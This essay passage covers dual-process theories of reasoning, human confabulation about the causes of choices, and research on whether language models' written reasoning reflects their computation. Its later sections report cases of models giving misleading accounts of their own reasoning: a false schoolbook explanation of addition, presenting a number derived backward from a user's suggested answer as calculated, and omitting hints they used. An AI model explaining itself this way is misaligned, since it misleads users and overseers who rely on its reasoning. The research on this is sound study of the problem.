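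A language model computes each word, or part of a word, in one pass through its layers, which is roughly comparable to one settling. If it writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of the input to later passes, so the model can carry out a longer sequence of computations than fits in one pass. This resembles rational inference, but Hinton's definition also requires that units change what they represent, and writing a step does not guarantee that.

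### Believing two answers at once

Psychologists have proposed theories of two kinds of thinking since the 1970s, according to Evans and Stanovich (2013). Sloman (1996) argued in *The Empirical Case for Two Systems of Reasoning* that people have two separate systems, one that works by association and another that follows rules. His main evidence is that people sometimes believe two contradictory answers to the same problem.

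The best-known case is Tversky and Kahneman's problem about Linda, a bright, outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants decide whether Linda is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. In some versions, more than 80% choose the second option, although two things are never more likely to be true together than either is alone. Sloman could follow the proof of this and still feel that the feminist bank teller was more likely.

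Mugg (2013), in *Simultaneous Contradictory Belief and the Two-Systems Hypothesis*, sets out the argument in steps, which come to this:

1. People sometimes believe two contradictory answers at the same time.
2. A single reasoning system gives only one answer at a time.
3. So people have more than one reasoning system.

Mugg accepts the second step but thinks Sloman never establishes the first. In one of Sloman's experiments, participants learned that every piece of electronic equipment has "magnetic picofluctuation". On average, they gave a probability of 0.89 that all audio equipment has it too, but only 0.76 for all kitchen appliances, even when they had agreed that all kitchen appliances are electronic. They later conceded that there was good reason to answer 1, but defended their original answers. Mugg replies that they may have been unsure what counts as a kitchen appliance, since a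 hand-operated egg beater arguably does, and that once the experimenter removed that doubt, they were answering a different question.

Sloman asked five colleagues to compare their experience of the Linda problem with two visual illusions. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines still look unequal after you have measured them and know they are equal. The Necker cube is a drawing you can see in two ways, but never both at once. All five said the Linda problem was like the Müller-Lyer illusion. Mugg objects that psychologists who know the theory are poor witnesses. He proposes testing whether people who accept the right answer have less mental energy for a later task, because they must keep suppressing the wrong answer. This would be a weak test today, since a joint study by 23 laboratories in 2016 found almost no sign of such depletion.

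The second step is also open to doubt. Sloman's definition of belief includes even feelings too weak to act on. A single network can give some support to two answers at once, as Glöckner and Betsch's model does before it settles on an option. That network would already count as believing both answers under Sloman's definition.

### Association or rule?

Gigerenzer and Regier (1996), in *How Do We Tell an Association From a Rule?*, object that Sloman treats several different distinctions as if they were the same. He sometimes describes his associative system as responding to similarity and to events that occur close together in time, and elsewhere as whatever combines soft constraints or whatever Hinton would call intuitive.

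A Bayesian network, a program that calculates probabilities from many uncertain pieces of evidence, should count as associative because it combines soft constraints, but also as rule-based because it explicitly follows the laws of probability. Sloman attributes the correct answer to the Linda problem to a system he describes as sequential, even though the answer takes only a single application of one rule. He concedes that rules can also describe any associative process, as the dispute over invented verbs has shown in detail.

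They also doubt that similarity explains the popular answer about Linda. Many participants seem to interpret the question in a way that makes their answer correct. Suppose that of 100 women who fit the description, five are bank tellers, and four of those five are active feminists:

| How the participant reads the question | Bank teller | Bank teller and feminist |
|---|---|---|
| Literally | 5% | 4% |
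| "Bank teller" means one who is not a feminist | 1% | 4% |
| The second option asks how likely a bank teller is to be a feminist | 5% | 80% |

Gigerenzer and Regier cite estimates that 30–40% of participants read it the second way and about 18% the third way. Together these are fewer than the 80–90% who choose the feminist bank teller, so misreading probably doesn't explain all of those choices. Still, two conflicting answers can come from two readings of a question instead of two systems.

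They advise Sloman to keep one definition, under which an inference is associative only if shared features or closeness in time can account for it. They find Hinton's different distinction much clearer. Another advantage of Hinton's distinction is that researchers can apply it to a language model, because they can control whether the model answers immediately or writes out intermediate steps.

### Trick questions and written steps

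In 2023 Thilo Hagendorff, Sarah Fabi and Michal Kosinski made this comparison in *Nature Computational Science*. They used new versions of problems like this one: A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

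Among earlier models, larger ones were more likely to give the tempting wrong answer, because the smallest often failed to understand the question. A late version of GPT-3 got only about 5% of these problems right, whereas GPT-4 got about 96%. GPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning, but it remained accurate when the researchers told it to answer briefly without steps, so written steps cannot explain all of the improvement. Training may have enabled GPT-4 to reach the right answer in a single pass, as practice does for people, or its training text may have included many similar puzzles.

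Reasoning models appeared soon afterwards. These are language models given extra training to write long reasoning before they answer, mostly with rewards for correct final answers. DeepSeek reported in 2025 that such training raised the score of its R1-Zero model from 15.6% to 71% on problems from an American mathematics competition. The model's written reasoning also grew much longer. But training changed the model's weights as well, so the figures do not show how much of the gain came from having more steps.

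Later that year, researchers at Apple tested whether reasoning models could carry out a procedure reliably. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 7 disks take 127 moves and 10 take 1,023. The models solved small puzzles but failed completely beyond a certain size. Giving them the exact procedure hardly helped, which suggests that they could not reliably follow explicit instructions.

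A tiny error rate could produce much the same result. A model that gets 99.9% of its moves right and never corrects a mistake would finish the 7-disk puzzle, which takes 127 moves, about 88% of the time, but the 10-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023, only about 36% of the time. We would expect this pattern from a network that follows rules approximately, as Smolensky's would. In a reply, Alex Lawsen pointed out that some of the longest solutions were longer than the models could write, and that models did much better when they could answer with a short program that generates the moves. The failures therefore do not show that the models had not learned the procedure.

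On everyday problems, more recent reasoning models have left many intuitive mistakes behind, as Studdiford and Lupyan found with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2.

### Language models as intuition

In *Roles of LLMs in the Overall Mental Architecture*, Sun (2024) argues that language models correspond to human intuition, and that explicit reasoning needs something more. Intuition and language models both learn from long experience, rely on similarity and statistical patterns, work without step-by-step control, and often break strict rules. Sun agrees with Dreyfus and Dreyfus that symbolic programs could not capture intuition, but thinks neural networks can.

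Sun supports the comparison with experiments on models from 2022 and 2023. In one, a model had to work out what someone with a false belief would think. It was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people. In another, a model judged logical arguments more accurately when the correct conclusion was believable, as people do.

One could object that a model only behaves as if it had intuition. Sun answers that a system without intuition could hardly show a broad range of intuitive behaviour. This is reasonable if intuition just means judging without consciously applying rules, but less convincing if it also requires reaching judgements as people do. Centaur predicted human choices well without sharing people's limits on memory.

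Sun would add a separate system of symbols for explicit reasoning. In Clarion, his model of the mind, every major part has a network for implicit processes and a set of symbols and rules for explicit ones, and the two work together. He accepts that larger language models may eventually manage symbolic reasoning by themselves, but would still prefer a separate system because people can inspect and control it more easily.

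Reasoning models look more like Smolensky's design than Sun's, because the same weights produce the quick answers and the written steps. Their success makes a separate system seem less necessary for getting the right answer. But it does not affect Sun's point about inspection, because a correct answer does not show that the written steps produced it.

### Reasons that people give

A faithful explanation names what actually produced the answer. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people's explanations of their own judgements often fail this standard. In one of their experiments, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers strongly preferred those further to the right:

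| Position | Far left | Second | Third | Far right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of choices | 12% | 17% | 31% | 40% |

None of the shoppers mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. In another experiment, people who had memorised the words "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

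Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgements by picking a plausible cause, just as an observer would. This fits the trouble interviewers had getting rules from experts. It also fits the libel experiment, in which students' opinions of the evidence shifted towards a verdict before they committed to it. The emerging verdict had partly produced the opinions that a student might have cited as reasons for it.

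The stockings experiment is less conclusive than it looks. A shopper who examined the right-hand pair last may really have thought it had a finer knit and chosen it for that reason. She would then be right about the immediate cause of her choice and unaware only of what made the knit seem finer.

K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon objected more generally in 1980 that people accurately report what they are attending to if they think aloud while working, and go wrong mainly when they have to explain themselves afterwards. Someone who does long multiplication aloud is describing the steps she is using. Nisbett and Wilson's results are therefore a good reason to distrust explanations of intuitive judgements, but not every report of conscious reasoning.

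### Claude's account of its addition

Anthropic researchers compared a language model's explanation with its computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced its answer through a replacement model with readable features. They found two main routes, one that estimated the sum and another that found its last digit, using the fact that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. If the first route narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5.

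When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is the schoolbook method, but the researchers found no sign of it in the model's computation. The model had learned to add by being trained to get answers right, but it could learn to explain addition from text written by people, and nothing in the training required its explanation to match its computation.

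The explanation was partly right, because the last digit did come from 6 and 9. The model may also have taken the question as asking how to do the sum. The researchers also said their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. However, Llama does arithmetic using many small patterns, which independently suggests that a language model need not add the way schools teach.

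This explanation came after the answer. If the model had first written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1", later passes could have used that sentence, and carrying might have become part of the actual method. But steps written before the answer can also be misleading. In one example, the researchers asked the model to multiply the cosine of a large number by 5 and round down, and mentioned that their own answer was 4. The model could not calculate the cosine internally. Its features showed that it had divided 4 by 5 to find a cosine that would fit, but its written steps presented this number as if it had been calculated from the large number.

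### Hints that go unmentioned

The tracing method is slow, so it can check only a few examples. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic devised a test for larger numbers of cases. They gave reasoning models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the change, so a faithful explanation should mention the hint. They also corrected their figures for changes that would have happened by chance.

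On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Claude's unfaithful explanations were longer on average than its faithful ones, so lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded correct answers made the model mention hints more often at first, but the rate soon levelled off well below 50%.

A model can use a hint like this without writing anything, since it only has to copy a letter. The research organisation METR therefore tried hints that the models had to work through in several steps before using them, and the models nearly always mentioned these. So written reasoning seems more reliable when the model needs it than when a single pass would have been enough. The hints may also have influenced the models as position influenced the shoppers, by making one answer look better before the model began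 to argue for it.

Agreement between a stated rule and an answer is weaker evidence that the rule led to the answer. GPT-4's answers about "wudsy" objects usually fitted the rule it had just stated, but something else could have produced both the rule and the answers. To find out whether the written reasoning affects the answers, researchers have to change the reasoning and see whether the answers change.

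In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut short an earlier Anthropic model's reasoning or inserted a mistake into it, then had the model answer. On algebra word problems the answer often changed, which shows that the model was relying on what it had written. The answer seldom changed on easy science questions, so the model had probably reached it without the steps. Even where the answer does change, the written steps may be only part of the cause, because the model produces each step in a pass through the network that nobody has explained.

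### Reporting an internal state

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Anthropic's Jack Lindsey tested more directly whether a model can put its internal states into words. He found the direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a concept, added it to the activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Because he had chosen the concept, he knew what a correct report would be.

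Claude Opus 4.1, the best-performing model, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time when it was injected at the right layer and strength. In trials without an injection, the model did not claim to notice one. Its correct reports therefore depended on its activations rather than lucky guesses. But it did not report most injections, and injections do not occur in ordinary use.

In another test, Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's answer and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. The model usually called the word a mistake. When he also added the direction for "bread" to the model's activations from before the word appeared, the model more often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. The model was apparently checking its earlier activations, which someone reading only the text could not do. But the reason it gave was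 still false, because Lindsey had inserted the word.
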